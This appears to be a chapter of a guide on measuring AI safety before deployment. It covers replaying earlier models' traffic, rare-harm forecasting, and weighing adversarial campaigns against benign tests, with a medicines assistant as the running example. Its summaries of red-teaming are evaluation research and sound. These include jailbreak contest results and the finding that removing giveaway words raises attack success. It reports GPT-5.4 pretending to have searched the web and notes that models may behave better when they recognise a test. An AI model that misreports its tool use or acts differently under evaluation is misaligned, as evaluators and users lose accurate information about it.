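Before release, a new version of an assistant has no logs of its own. Williams and colleagues tested a method that uses its predecessor's logs instead, which they call deployment simulation. They picked user messages at random from an earlier model's traffic, cut each conversation off after the chosen message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from sexual content to lying about the use of tools. After release, the team ran the same graders on the new model's real traffic to check the simulation's forecasts. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series models between August 2025 and March 2026.

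The team compared the method with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", which are real prompts that had caused misbehaviour before. In 13 cases, the real rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation got the direction of change right in 12 of those cases, and the challenging prompts in 7. For example, GPT-5.1 helped with violent wrongdoing more often than GPT-5 on the challenging prompts (4.1% against 1.8%). In real use it did so less often (19.7 against 35.2 per 100,000 replies), and the simulation had predicted a decrease.

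In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the forecast rates were off by a median factor of 1.5, but some errors were much larger. For example, GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. The forecast rate for this behavior was 1.7 per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

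The simulation did about as well overall as a much simpler forecast, which assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as the model before it. The simulation was closer in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but nobody knows before release which categories those will be. The comparison was reasonably fair because the team froze its GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the real results, although it did so after the model's release. The team later corrected mistakes in the comparison figures, and the corrections made the simulation look slightly worse.

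Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test system and the live one, not from changes in what users asked. The team estimated that a perfect copy of the live system would have cut the largest error to about 2.5 times. That is encouraging for the medicines assistant, which uses few tools and should be easy to copy. OpenAI has kept using the method. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, the company simulated Astra's deployment on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

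Replay can hide faults in the new model because the earlier replies in each conversation come from the old one. For example, if last year's assistant always asked for a child's weight before giving dosing advice and the new one doesn't, many of the replayed conversations will already contain the weight, and the new version will look safer than it is. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful gain from simulating several turns, but an evaluator who suspects this kind of fault should also replay conversations from the first message.

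### Imitations and public prompt sets

Outside evaluators rarely see a developer's logs, which contain private conversations. They can instead use conversations that people have agreed to publish, or have a model write questions that imitate those of real users.

| Source | Cost | Privacy | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | High to set up, then cheap to reuse | Needs permission and removal of personal details | Highest, if the logs are recent and complete |
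| Model-written imitations | A few cents per question | Little risk unless the model copies from real questions | Uncertain until someone compares them with real questions |
| Public prompt sets | Almost free | Users agreed to publication | Real questions, but from other users and often old |

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. WildChat users got free access to ChatGPT models in return for sharing their chats. The conversations were short, and 3% were only a greeting, but 95% of the predicted rates fell within a factor of about 11 of the real ones. In the comparison by Williams and colleagues, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with OpenAI's recent traffic.

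An error of 2.44 times is tolerable if the estimated harm rate is 1 in 10,000 and the limit is 1 in 1,000, but too large if the estimate is 1 in 1,500. That error is also an average across tasks. Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times larger for the six categories most closely tied to tools and longer tasks than for the rest, probably because WildChat contains so little of such work. A general collection may have just as few conversations about children's medicines. If only 1 in 500 is about a dose, 100,000 conversations provide 200 usable tests.

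A model can write as many test questions as an evaluator needs, but they may be too tidy, with correct spelling and the child's weight included, and the assistant may recognise them as artificial. They can still be good enough for comparing systems. Sheahan and Carroll ranked models by how often a judge found fault with their WildChat replies, and compared the ranking with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates artificial conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour. The 11 models in both rankings came out in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.97. This supports using artificial questions to test a claim that one version is safer than another, but a ranking doesn't show how often either version causes harm. To check whether imitations are realistic, the evaluator of the medicines assistant could have a model rewrite a few hundred real questions, then ask a pharmacist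 who regularly answers such questions to pick out the fakes.

### When test questions and real questions differ

Suppose the assistant has the spoon fault described earlier. Its harm rate is 0.5% in the company's app, where 1% of questions involve spoons, and 30% at a children's clinic, where 60% do. The evaluator tests it on 3,000 questions from a public set in which adults ask only about their own tablets, and it passes them all. The harm rate on the test population is zero, and the rule of three correctly puts it below 0.1%. But the set has no spoon questions, so the passes give no information about how often the fault causes harm in the app or the clinic, and another 3,000 questions from the same set would not help.

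The further assumption that Kaur requires to link the test to deployment can be expressed as a number, c. If no kind of question is more than c times as common in deployment as in the test, and each kind is equally risky in both, the harm rate in deployment is at most c times the harm rate in the test. Any kind of question missing from the test adds its whole share of deployment traffic to the limit. In the app, the missing spoon questions make up 1% of traffic, so they raise the limit from 0.1% to about 1.1%. If the evaluator draws a new sample in which 0.2% of the questions involve spoons, a fifth of their real share, then c is 5, and 3,000 passes would limit the harm rate to 0.5%. Matching the real share brings the limit back to 0.1%.

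GPT-5.4 produced no extremist content in response to OpenAI's challenging prompts, but it produced some in 4.6 of every 100,000 replies in real use.

Kaur compared prompts from two well-known attack sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations, to measure how far the attack sets are from ordinary use. The attack prompts had an average similarity in meaning of about 0.19 to one another and 0.055 to the real queries. The scores for wording were almost the same, at 0.18 and 0.057.

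Part of this gap must come from the variety of real queries. A request for a pasta recipe and a question about a spreadsheet would also get a low similarity score, although both are ordinary use. The measurement still makes it hard to argue that passing AdvBench shows how a system treats ordinary users. It doesn't test whether AdvBench resembles real attacks, because LMSYS-Chat-1M samples ordinary use. Kaur points out that AdvBench's prompts could be far from everyday questions and still be close to what attackers write. Checking this would require a large public collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of none.

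Even a high similarity score would not show that the tests represent real use well enough to reveal rare harms. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, prove that two populations can be almost identical by two standard measures of distance and still differ enormously in their worst cases. They add a dangerous kind of input to one population at a rate of 2 in N. As N grows, the measured distance shrinks towards zero, but the gap between the one-in-N worst cases can remain arbitrarily large.

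### From a sample to a million questions

If the sample represents real use, the simplest way to estimate the expected number of failures is to multiply the failure rate by the number of queries. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses this method. At the weighted rate of 0.054%, an assistant that answers a million questions a month would give about 540 dangerous answers a month. The method is little help when a test finds no failures. If none occur in 3,000 questions, the estimate for the same assistant is zero dangerous answers a month, with an upper bound of 1,000.

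In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each test question by measuring how close it came to causing a failure. A language model's answers vary between attempts, so a question that got a safe answer once might get a dangerous one if asked a thousand times. They call the chance of a bad answer to a given question its elicitation probability, p. They use the pattern among the test questions with the highest p to forecast how high p will be for the worst question in a much larger deployment.

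They first convert each probability into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. Let S be the share of questions that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, suggests that among the highest scores the logarithm of S falls roughly in a straight line:

ln S = aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. To estimate the probability for the worst of n questions in deployment, they set S to 1/n, read the score off the line and convert it back.

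Suppose the evaluator tests 1,000 dosing questions. The riskiest gets a dangerous answer 1 time in 1,000 (10 to the power −3) and the tenth riskiest 1 time in 10,000 (10 to the power −4). Asking each question once would very probably have produced no dangerous answers. For simplicity, this example draws the line through these two points alone. The exponent shrinks by a quarter, from 4 to 3, between the worst question in 100 and the worst in 1,000. On a straight line, each further tenfold increase in the number of questions shrinks it by another quarter, to 2.25 for the worst of 10,000 and 1.69 for the worst of 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 questions is therefore forecast to get a dangerous answer about 2% of the time.

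The total risk can be high even when no single question is very risky. If each of a million questions has a one-in-a-million chance of a dangerous answer, the chance of at least one dangerous answer is 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this total risk by drawing elicitation probabilities from the test results and the extended line.

The researchers' main experiments used requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast 90,000. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. But the average error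 was a factor of about 50 (1.7 on a logarithmic scale), so the forecasts that missed must often have been far off.

Measuring elicitation probabilities by asking 1,000 questions 10,000 times each would cost $500,000 at the 5 cents per answer assumed earlier. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided this cost by calculating the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) identifies this substitute as a limitation and offers a cheaper way to estimate the chance of any harmful answer. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, save effort by repeatedly shifting the sampling towards partial answers that seem to be leading to the harm. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling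 in Large Language Models*, use more of the samples on harder problems. In the dosing test, only the ten riskiest questions affect the line, so the evaluator can stop sampling the others early.

Jones and colleagues assumed in all of their forecasts that test and deployment queries came from the same population. Schwarzer and Niekum later tried the method on real prompts, using WildChat messages marked as toxic. They drew 44 prompts at a time and forecast the highest probability, among the prompts in a larger set, that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. For all eleven models, the typical forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst size, the true probability was between 5 and 246 times the forecast.

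Forty-four prompts is a very small sample, so this is a harsh test, but the errors did not shrink steadily with more prompts. On a closely related score for one small model, the average forecast was too low with 1,000 prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and much too high with 25,000. An evaluator therefore can't correct the forecast with a fixed safety margin. Schwarzer and Niekum propose retraining the model so that its worst cases follow the line more closely. That worked in several of their experiments, but it is an option for developers, not outside evaluators.

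The most worrying errors come from kinds of questions missing from the sample. If 1 dosing question in 10,000 concerns a medicine whose name the assistant confuses with another, a sample of 1,000 will contain no such question 90% of the time, but the assistant will get about a hundred of them in a month with a million dosing questions. When the sample contains none, its ten highest scores won't reflect the confusion, so the evaluator will find it only by testing for mixed-up medicine names.

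## Selecting adversarial tests that separate safe from unsafe systems

A random sample of ordinary questions may include none about medicines with similar names, but an evaluator who suspects that a system confuses them can write fifty such questions in an afternoon. Deciding which attacks to spend money on is harder. Published results usually give an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produced the harm. The attack with the highest rate can be a bad choice, because an attack that succeeds against every system doesn't help the evaluator tell whether the one being tested is safe.

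### How much a failed attack reveals

Kaur describes an attack by two probabilities. The chance that it succeeds against an unsafe system is q1, and the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one is q0. If the attack fails, the system has passed the test, and the likelihood ratio is (1 − q1)/(1 − q0). The attack's discrimination is the size of that ratio in bits:

discrimination = |log2[(1 − q1)/(1 − q0)]|

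Suppose a type of adversarial campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe assistants and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails, the likelihood ratio of unsafe to acceptable is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11, which is 3.17 bits of evidence that the assistant is acceptable. An evaluator who started at even odds would then put the chance that the assistant is unsafe at 10%. Kaur calculates that an assistant would have to pass about 4,400 prompts on a fixed benchmark to provide as much evidence, if unsafe assistants cause harm on 1 in 1,000 of those prompts and acceptable ones on 1 in 2,000.

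Now suppose that another campaign also succeeds against 90% of unsafe assistants, but against 85% of acceptable ones. If it fails, the ratio is 0.1/0.15, or 0.67, which is only 0.58 bits of evidence and lowers the probability of "unsafe" from 50% to 40%. Five such failures provide 2.92 bits, less than one failure of the first kind, even though both kinds of campaign succeed equally often against unsafe assistants.

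A successful attack has a different ratio, q1/q0, so an attack can be good at catching unsafe systems and poor at clearing acceptable ones.

| Success on unsafe systems (q1) | Success on acceptable systems (q0) | Bits towards "acceptable" if it fails | Bits towards "unsafe" if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 3.17 | 3.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 4.91 |

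An attack can succeed even against an acceptable system. One reason is that the claim may allow some successes. If the developer claims that fewer than one in ten practised tricksters would succeed, q0 can be almost 0.1. Another is that the test may count answers as failures when the claim permits them, such as a good medicines assistant's answers to requests for medical advice. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, built the prompt set *ClearHarm* partly because some developers' rules allow a model to answer many of the questions in earlier sets, including requests of this kind.

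The size of q1 depends on how easily attackers can break an "unsafe" system. The claim about tricksters needed 29 campaigns because they had to rule out an assistant that exactly one in ten attackers could break. In the example where a single campaign is worth 3.17 bits, it is worth that much only because the unsafe assistant is much easier to break. If "unsafe" means that one attacker in five succeeds and "acceptable" means that one in twenty does, a failed campaign provides 0.25 bits, and it takes 14 failed campaigns to cut the odds that the system is unsafe tenfold.

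### Measuring the two probabilities

The evaluator estimates q1 by running the attack several times on a positive control, a system known to be unsafe, and estimates q0 in the same way on a negative control, a system known to be acceptable. For the medicines assistant, the positive control could be an old version with the teaspoon fault, and the negative control could be the design that only copies doses from a table that pharmacists have checked.

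Suppose the attack succeeds in 9 of 10 campaigns on the positive control and 1 of 10 on the negative one. The best estimate of its discrimination is 3.17 bits, but with so few campaigns, one-sided 95% bounds allow q1 to be as low as 0.61 and q0 as high as 0.39. A failed campaign would then provide only 0.62 bits. With 90 successes in 100 and 10 in 100, the same cautious calculation gives about 2.35 bits. At $2,600 each, those 200 campaigns would cost $520,000, so only an automated attack is likely to be tested this thoroughly.

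The controls also have to resemble the systems the evaluator is trying to tell apart. A ready-made candidate for a positive control is a "helpful-only" model, which has no training to refuse harmful requests. FAR.AI's *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap between Safety Trained and Helpful Only* compares such models with safety-trained ones. A helpful-only model suits a claim that a model lacks some dangerous knowledge, because it shows whether the test can elicit that knowledge at all. It is a poor control for a claim about resisting attackers. Even the weakest campaign will succeed against a model that refuses nothing, so q1 is near 1 and the formula gives a very large number of bits for an attack that a mediocre safeguard would stop. For that claim, a better control has safeguards with a known weakness about as serious as the one the evaluator fears.

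The table-copying design has a similar problem. It may be so hard to break that q0 is lower than it would be for an ordinary acceptable assistant, which would also make the attack look better at separating safe from unsafe systems than it is.

Kaur considers q0 harder to estimate than q1 and suggests using an upper bound when there is no good negative control. If q1 is 0.9 and the evaluator can argue only that the attack succeeds against acceptable assistants at most half the time, a failed campaign still provides at least log2(0.5/0.1) ≈ 2.3 bits of evidence.

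Without an estimate of q1, an evaluator can report that a skilled tester spent three days and got no dangerous answer, but can't calculate how much that should change the odds that the system is safe. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build suitable reference models but almost never report how often their attacks succeed against these models. Even a measured q1 will be too high if the tested system, unlike the control, recognises the test and behaves better because of it.

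Testing several real products side by side is a partial substitute for controls. For the *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI tried 1,000 random jailbreaks (attacks meant to get past a model's safeguards) and 500 that experts had guided. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the same attacks under the same conditions produced hundreds of reliable jailbreaks against the two weakest of four leading models, and the spread between models was very wide. The attacks clearly separate the models, but they don't show which ones are acceptable, because that would take evidence of safety that doesn't come from the attacks.

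### Testability

Software engineers faced the same problem decades ago. A program may pass a long run of tests because it is sound or because the tests are bad at finding faults. *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment* (Bertolino and Strigini, 1996) analyses this using testability, roughly the probability that a program fails under test if it contains at least one fault. Testability corresponds to q1, and q0 is zero because a fault-free program never fails in their model.

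Suppose a program has a 50% chance of being fault-free. If a faulty version would fail each test with probability 0.01, it would pass 300 independent tests only 5% of the time, so 300 passes raise the chance that the program is fault-free to 95%. If the failure probability per test is instead 0.0001, 300 passes raise that chance only to 51%.

The probability that a program is fault-free before testing also matters. Bertolino and Strigini criticise earlier work for reporting only a confidence level, because two programs can have the same confidence level and deserve very different degrees of trust. If only 1% of programs of this kind are fault-free, 300 passed tests at a testability of 0.01 raise the probability that one is fault-free to only 17%.

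Large language models are expected to have faults, so high testability has drawbacks as well as benefits. Suppose 99% of assistants of each of two designs contain a dosing fault, which causes harm in 1 question in 100 in design A and 1 in 10,000 in design B. If an assistant of each design passes 100 tests, the design A assistant is more likely to be fault-free (2.7% against 1.0%), but its expected harm rate is nearly 100 times as high. Bertolino and Strigini show more generally that raising the testability of a program that is probably faulty can make it less trustworthy, even after it passes its tests.

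Safer methods make faults easier to detect without making them more harmful. Bertolino and Strigini discuss checkers that inspect a program's internal state as well as its output. An evaluator could similarly check the assistant's arithmetic as well as its answer, and catch a wrong conversion from teaspoons even if a second mistake cancelled it out. A well-chosen attack also makes a fault more likely to show up without changing the assistant.

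### Why a campaign is one trial

Because each message in an adaptive campaign depends on the earlier replies, q1 and q0 describe the whole campaign, and a hundred unsuccessful messages count as one pass. A hundred independent passes would give a 95% upper bound of about 3% on the attack's success rate, but one pass only gives an upper bound of 95%.

In *CART*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) describe a Microsoft system that shows how closely the tests in a campaign depend on one another. One model writes each test, the target answers it, and another model judges the answer. The result influences the choice of the next test. In one run of 99 tests, the first 12 found nothing. The 13th found a weakness, and the system aimed 58 of the remaining 87 tests at the two weakest categories. An evaluator who stopped after 12 tests would have reported no weaknesses. Treating all 99 as separate trials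 could have meant counting the same weakness many times.

A public contest in November 2026 produced very different success rates per message and per participant. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models. Only 2.8% of the messages broke a model, but 1,179 people, or 26%, broke at least one. If every message had an independent 2.8% chance of success, anyone who sent 100 would have had a 94% chance of breaking a model. The average participant sent more than 1,200, yet 74% of participants never broke one. Many may have given up after a few messages, and some people are much better at breaking models than others.

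Neither rate is the right one for testing a claim about a stated attacker. The 26% mixes beginners with experts and counts a break of any of the models. The per-message rate is useful for ranking models, and in this contest it ran from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. But the same per-message rate is compatible with almost any success rate for a whole campaign. At 0.3%, 95% of attackers would succeed within 1,000 messages if messages were independent, but hardly any would if a handful of experts produced all the breaks.

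### Paired cases

When an attack succeeds, the evaluator still has to check whether the attack was the cause, since the assistant might have given the same answer to a plain request. The evaluator can test each request in three versions: plain, under attack, and as a harmless question that looks similar. The plain request might ask how much of a sedative would kill someone, and the harmless one might ask how much of it doctors usually prescribe. Because a model's answers vary, the evaluator should run each version several times.

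| Plain request | Same request under attack | Harmless look-alike | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answer | Harmful answer | Helpful answer | The attack caused the failure |
| Harmful answer | Harmful answer | Helpful answer | The assistant has no working safeguard on this topic |
| Safe answer | Safe answer | Helpful answer | The assistant withstood the attack |
| Safe answer | Safe answer | Refusal | The assistant avoids the whole topic |
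| Harmful answer | Safe answer | Helpful answer | The attack alerted or confused the assistant |

Without a harmless question that resembles the dangerous one, an assistant that refuses every question about sedatives would get the same score as one that can tell a dangerous question from an ordinary one.

Pairing also gives more evidence from the same number of tests. Suppose 20 of 200 requests get a harmful answer when plain and 36 do under attack. If the plain and attacked requests were two unrelated sets of 200, a gap this large would arise by chance about 1 time in 100. With pairs, the evaluator can ignore the requests that came out the same way both times. If 20 requests went from safe to harmful under attack and 4 went the other way, chance would produce a split at least that lopsided only about 1 time in 1,300.

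Benign and adversarial versions of a test can be compared only if they use the same measure of harm. Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale*, built 1,600 scenarios for AI agents, which act through software tools, and gave each scenario one benign version and two attacked versions. "Success" in the attacked versions means the harm occurred, and the averages were 90.6% and 93.9%. In the benign version it means the agent completed its ordinary task, and the average was 70.5%. They present the 20-point difference between 90.6% and 70.5% as the effect of their adaptive attacker, but the two figures measure different things. It would be more useful to compare the 90.6% with how often the same harm occurred when no attacker was present.

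The attacks also succeeded between 83% and 98% of the time against each of the four agent frameworks in the study. All four may be unsafe, but without a negative control, it is equally possible that the attacks would succeed nearly as often against an acceptable agent.

### Plain, fixed and adaptive results

MLCommons, an industry group that develops benchmarks, tested 39 systems built on models that anyone can download, using 1,200 hazardous prompts, first plain and then with a range of known attacks (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025, *AILuminate Security*). The share of acceptable answers fell from 79.9% to 60.1% under attack. For specialised advice, the category closest to dosing questions, it fell from 84.9% to 64.6%. Every system scored worse under attack, and 35 of the 39 dropped by at least one grade.

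The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. On 921 labelled items that the team had adapted to the attacks, the automated judge missed 17.1% of harmful answers and wrongly flagged 29.7% of acceptable ones. On the plain prompts, it flagged only 20.1% of all answers, so it must have raised false alarms at a lower rate there. If the attacks caused the extra false alarms, part of the 20-point gap comes from the judge.

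The gap also depends on the choice of attacks. All but one of the tactics cut at least one system's score by more than 30 points, but the weakest had almost no effect on average. The benchmark gives every tactic equal weight, so adding more weak ones would make all the systems look more resistant. To separate safe systems from unsafe ones, an evaluator would prefer a tactic that greatly lowers the scores of unsafe systems but has little effect on safe ones.

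Fixed attack sets can also be too easy to recognise. Many prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench contain words that give away a harmful purpose, and models seem to react to those words more than to the request itself. Attacks succeed about 4% of the time on AdvBench and 11% on HarmBench with the original wording, but about 88% and 81% of the time without the giveaway words. A system that has learned to do little more than spot these words would pass the original sets, so their q1 is low and a clean result is weak evidence of safety. The reworded prompts don't necessarily separate systems better, because they work much more often on every model in the comparison, and q0 may have risen along with q1.

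Adaptive testing usually finds more failures than replaying stored prompts. Zhang and colleagues compared the two on seven models, using cases from risk frameworks, harm benchmarks and tests of agents. Adaptive testing found a higher failure rate wherever replay results were available for comparison. The gap was widest for agents, where replay found almost no failures.

The researchers then kept one target, Kimi K2.6, and tried all 49 combinations of seven models as test writer and judge. Replaying stored prompts gave failure rates between 0% and 5.5%, depending on the judge, while adaptive testing gave rates between 8.1% and 77%. The choice of test writer accounted for 74% of the variation and the choice of judge for 6%, with the rest coming from particular pairings. Tests written by GPT-5.5 produced an average failure rate of 57.8%, compared with 25.8% for the next best writer. A failure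 rate from adaptive testing therefore depends heavily on the tester, and an evaluator who changes testers has to measure q1 and q0 again.

In these figures, Zhang and colleagues counted dangerous answers together with other faults, such as refusing safe requests and making false claims about the model's identity. On the harm benchmarks, explicit jailbreaks were among the less common failures. The adaptive tests also covered abilities that the stored prompts did not, which explains part of the gap. Each of the 49 results comes from a single run, so it counts as one trial, however many tests the run contained.

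A comparison with only one target can't show how well a tester separates safe systems from unsafe ones, so it doesn't establish that GPT-5.5 is the best tester for the medicines assistant. A weaker tester could be more useful if it almost never breaks an acceptable assistant. If a tester succeeds against 50% of unsafe assistants (q1 = 0.5) and 1% of acceptable ones (q0 = 0.01), a failed campaign provides 0.99 bits of evidence that the assistant is acceptable. A failed campaign provides only 0.58 bits if the tester succeeds against 90% of unsafe assistants and 85% of acceptable ones.

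## Dividing a budget between benign and adversarial tests

An adversarial campaign that provides 3.17 bits of evidence when it fails may still be poor value, because the same money might buy more evidence from benign tests. To check, the evaluator multiplies the number of benign passes needed to provide 3.17 bits by the price of one benign test. This gives the campaign's break-even price. If the campaign costs more than that, benign tests are the better purchase.

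### Break-even prices

Kaur's exchange rate of about 4,400 benign passes to one such campaign applies when unsafe assistants give dangerous answers to 1 question in 1,000. The table covers other harm rates, with the acceptable rate always half the unsafe one. It includes results for benign tests that cost 15 cents each, as assumed earlier, and 50 cents each, which is roughly the cost if a pharmacist checks one answer in eleven instead of one in fifty.

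| Unsafe harm rate | Benign passes worth 3.17 bits | Break-even price at $0.15 per test | Break-even price at $0.50 per test | Same for a 0.58-bit campaign at $0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 436 | $65 | $218 | $40 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,400 | $660 | $2,200 | $400 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 44,000 | $6,600 | $22,000 | $4,050 |

At $2,600, the 3.17-bit campaign is far too expensive for a harm rate of 1 in 100 but good value for 1 in 10,000. It breaks even with benign testing at a harm rate of about 1 in 4,000 if a benign test costs 15 cents, and about 1 in 1,200 if it costs 50 cents. The 0.58-bit campaign takes as much of a tester's time but provides less than a fifth of the evidence.

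These prices compare clean results, which makes benign tests look better than they are. An acceptable assistant with a harm rate of 1 in 2,000 will fail about twice in 4,400 questions, which cuts the average evidence in its favour to just under 1 bit. One campaign in ten succeeds against an acceptable assistant, but campaigns still provide an average of about 2.5 bits in its favour. Matching that takes about 11,400 questions, so the break-even price at 1 in 1,000 rises to about $1,700 with 15-cent tests and $5,700 with 50-cent tests. With 50-cent tests, the $2,600 campaign therefore costs slightly more than the break-even price based on clean results, but less than half the one based on averages.

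The weak campaign does much worse by the second calculation. It usually succeeds against acceptable assistants too, so it provides less than 0.02 bits of information on average. About 80 benign questions would provide the same amount for $40.

Benign tests can be traded for an adversarial campaign only if both bear on the same pair of hypotheses. Here "unsafe" meant an assistant that gives dangerous answers to 1 ordinary question in 1,000 in the benign tests, but one that nine in ten campaigns can break in the adversarial test. An assistant could answer honest patients perfectly and still give in to someone who falsely claims to be a nurse. The 4,400 passes would be almost no evidence against that weakness, however little they cost.

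Both tests do bear on the same hypotheses if the question is whether the assistant still has the teaspoon fault. If its harm rate is 1 in 200 with the fault and 1 in 2,000 without it, about 490 benign passes provide 3.17 bits of evidence and cost $73. An evaluator who knows about the fault can instead ask only about spoons. A faulty assistant gets half of those questions wrong, so each pass provides about one bit. Four passes cost 60 cents and provide more evidence than the campaign.

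### Hunting for faults or sampling ordinary use

Testers who know where to look need far fewer tests, but they can be wrong about where the important faults are. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) analyses this trade-off for ordinary software by comparing debug testing, which looks for inputs likely to fail, with operational testing, which samples inputs as they occur in use. It judges each method by how reliable the program is after its developers have fixed every failure the tests found.

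Their model divides a program's failing inputs into failure regions. A failure region is the set of inputs that a single repair would fix. Each region has a failure rate q, the chance that an ordinary input falls in it, and a detection rate d, the chance that a debug test does. The model assumes that testers notice every failure and that each repair removes one whole region without creating new failures. A region that survives T tests still contributes q to the failure rate, so the expected failure rate after testing and repair is

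debug testing: sum over regions of q × (1 − d)^T

operational testing: sum over regions of q × (1 − q)^T

If there is only one region and both kinds of test cost the same, debug testing is better whenever d is larger than q. If debug tests cost more, they are still better if they increase the chance of hitting the region by a larger factor than they increase the cost.

Debug testing is much better than random sampling at finding a rare fault that someone has thought of, such as the earlier mix-up of medicine names that affects 1 dosing question in 10,000. Suppose a pharmacist writes questions about similar names, and one in twenty triggers the mix-up. Fifty of these questions have a 92% chance of revealing it. Random sampling would need about 25,600 questions, costing $3,850, for the same chance.

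Operational testing does better than debug testing if the debug tester concentrates on the wrong faults. Suppose the assistant has the spoon fault, which affects 1 question in 200, and fifty other faults that each affect one question in a million. A debug tester who focuses on strange cases has a 1% chance per test of hitting each of the fifty, but never thinks of spoons. After 500 tests and the repairs that follow, nearly all fifty are gone, but the harm rate is still 1 in 200. Testing 500 random questions instead would probably reveal only one fault, but would have a 92% chance of revealing the spoon fault. The expected harm rate after repair would be about 1 in 2,200. Frankl and colleagues call the debug tester's situation the "debugger's nightmare", because the tester keeps finding faults but barely reduces the harm rate.

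They also show that a tester with good intuition can do worse than chance. In one example, a program has one large failure region that 1 in 100 ordinary inputs hit, and five small ones, each hit by 1 in 1,000. Its failure rate is 1.5%, and the target is 1% or less, so the repairs have to remove either the large region or all five small ones. Each method gets six tests. The debug tester runs one test on each region, with a 1% chance of finding the large one.

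| Method | Finds at least one region | Reaches the target | Average failure rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational | 9% | 5.8% | 1.44% |
| Debug, certain to find each small region | 100% | 100% | 0.99% |
| Debug, 70% chance of finding each small region | 99.8% | 17.6% | 1.14% |
| Debug, 50% chance of finding each small region | 97% | 4.1% | 1.24% |

The paper lists the average in the second row as 0.10%, which must be an error because the large region survives 99% of the time. The tester in the last row almost always finds something but reaches the target less often than random sampling. Debug testing still has the better average in every row, so the choice of method depends on whether the claim concerns an average or a limit.

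*Comparing the Effectiveness of Testing Methods in Improving Programs* (Pizza and Strigini, 1998) illustrates the same conflict with two hypothetical testing methods. The first leaves programs with an average failure rate of 1%, but 4% of the programs have a rate above 2.5%. The second leaves a higher average, 1.5%, but fewer than one program in a thousand has a rate above 2.5%. A hospital that will install only one assistant may reasonably prefer the second method.

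The better choice also depends on the size of the budget. In another example from Frankl and colleagues, which they admit looks contrived, debug testing produces the more reliable program after 400 tests, and the two methods are equal at about 1,300. After 10,000 tests, the failure rate is 0.07% with operational testing and 0.19% with debug testing, because operational testing has gradually found small regions that the debug tester almost never hits.

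Frankl and colleagues advise against trusting debuggers' own opinion of their skill, and suggest that large organisations measure that skill. The positive controls described earlier are one way to do this, but a single control isn't enough. Pizza and Strigini point out that a test that finds nothing in one program may catch a common fault in the next, so a tester's skill has to be measured over many programs.

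### Testing again after a repair

Once a developer has used a test to repair a system, passing that test is no longer fair evidence about the system's harm rate. Suppose an assistant has a harm rate of 1 in 100, spread over hundreds of small faults. It fails 5 of 500 random questions, and the developer trains it to answer those five correctly. If the training fixed little else, the harm rate is still about 1 in 100, and a fresh sample of 500 would produce about five failures. But the assistant now passes all 500 original questions, so applying the rule of three to that result would wrongly put its harm rate below 0.6%.

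Real repairs usually correct the answers to more than one question. They can also create new faults, since retraining a language model may change its answers on unrelated subjects. The evaluator can't tell from the old questions which of these has happened. Frankl and colleagues similarly conclude that debug testing in general may greatly improve a program but can't show how reliable it has become.

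An old attack loses value in the same way. Suppose the developer trains the assistant to resist the approach used in the 3.17-bit campaign. Unsafe assistants with this training may resist that attack 80% of the time but still be easy to break by other means. A failed attack would then provide only 0.17 bits of evidence that the assistant is acceptable, instead of 3.17. The attack is still worth repeating to check that the old weakness hasn't come back.

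The evaluator should keep some questions hidden from the developer until the repairs are finished. Once the evaluator reveals a failed question, it should be used only for repairs, and a new random question should replace it in the test. Replacing 3,000 benign questions costs $450, but a new adversarial campaign costs $2,600 and needs a tester with new ideas. Each round of repairs therefore adds more to the adversarial budget than to the benign one.

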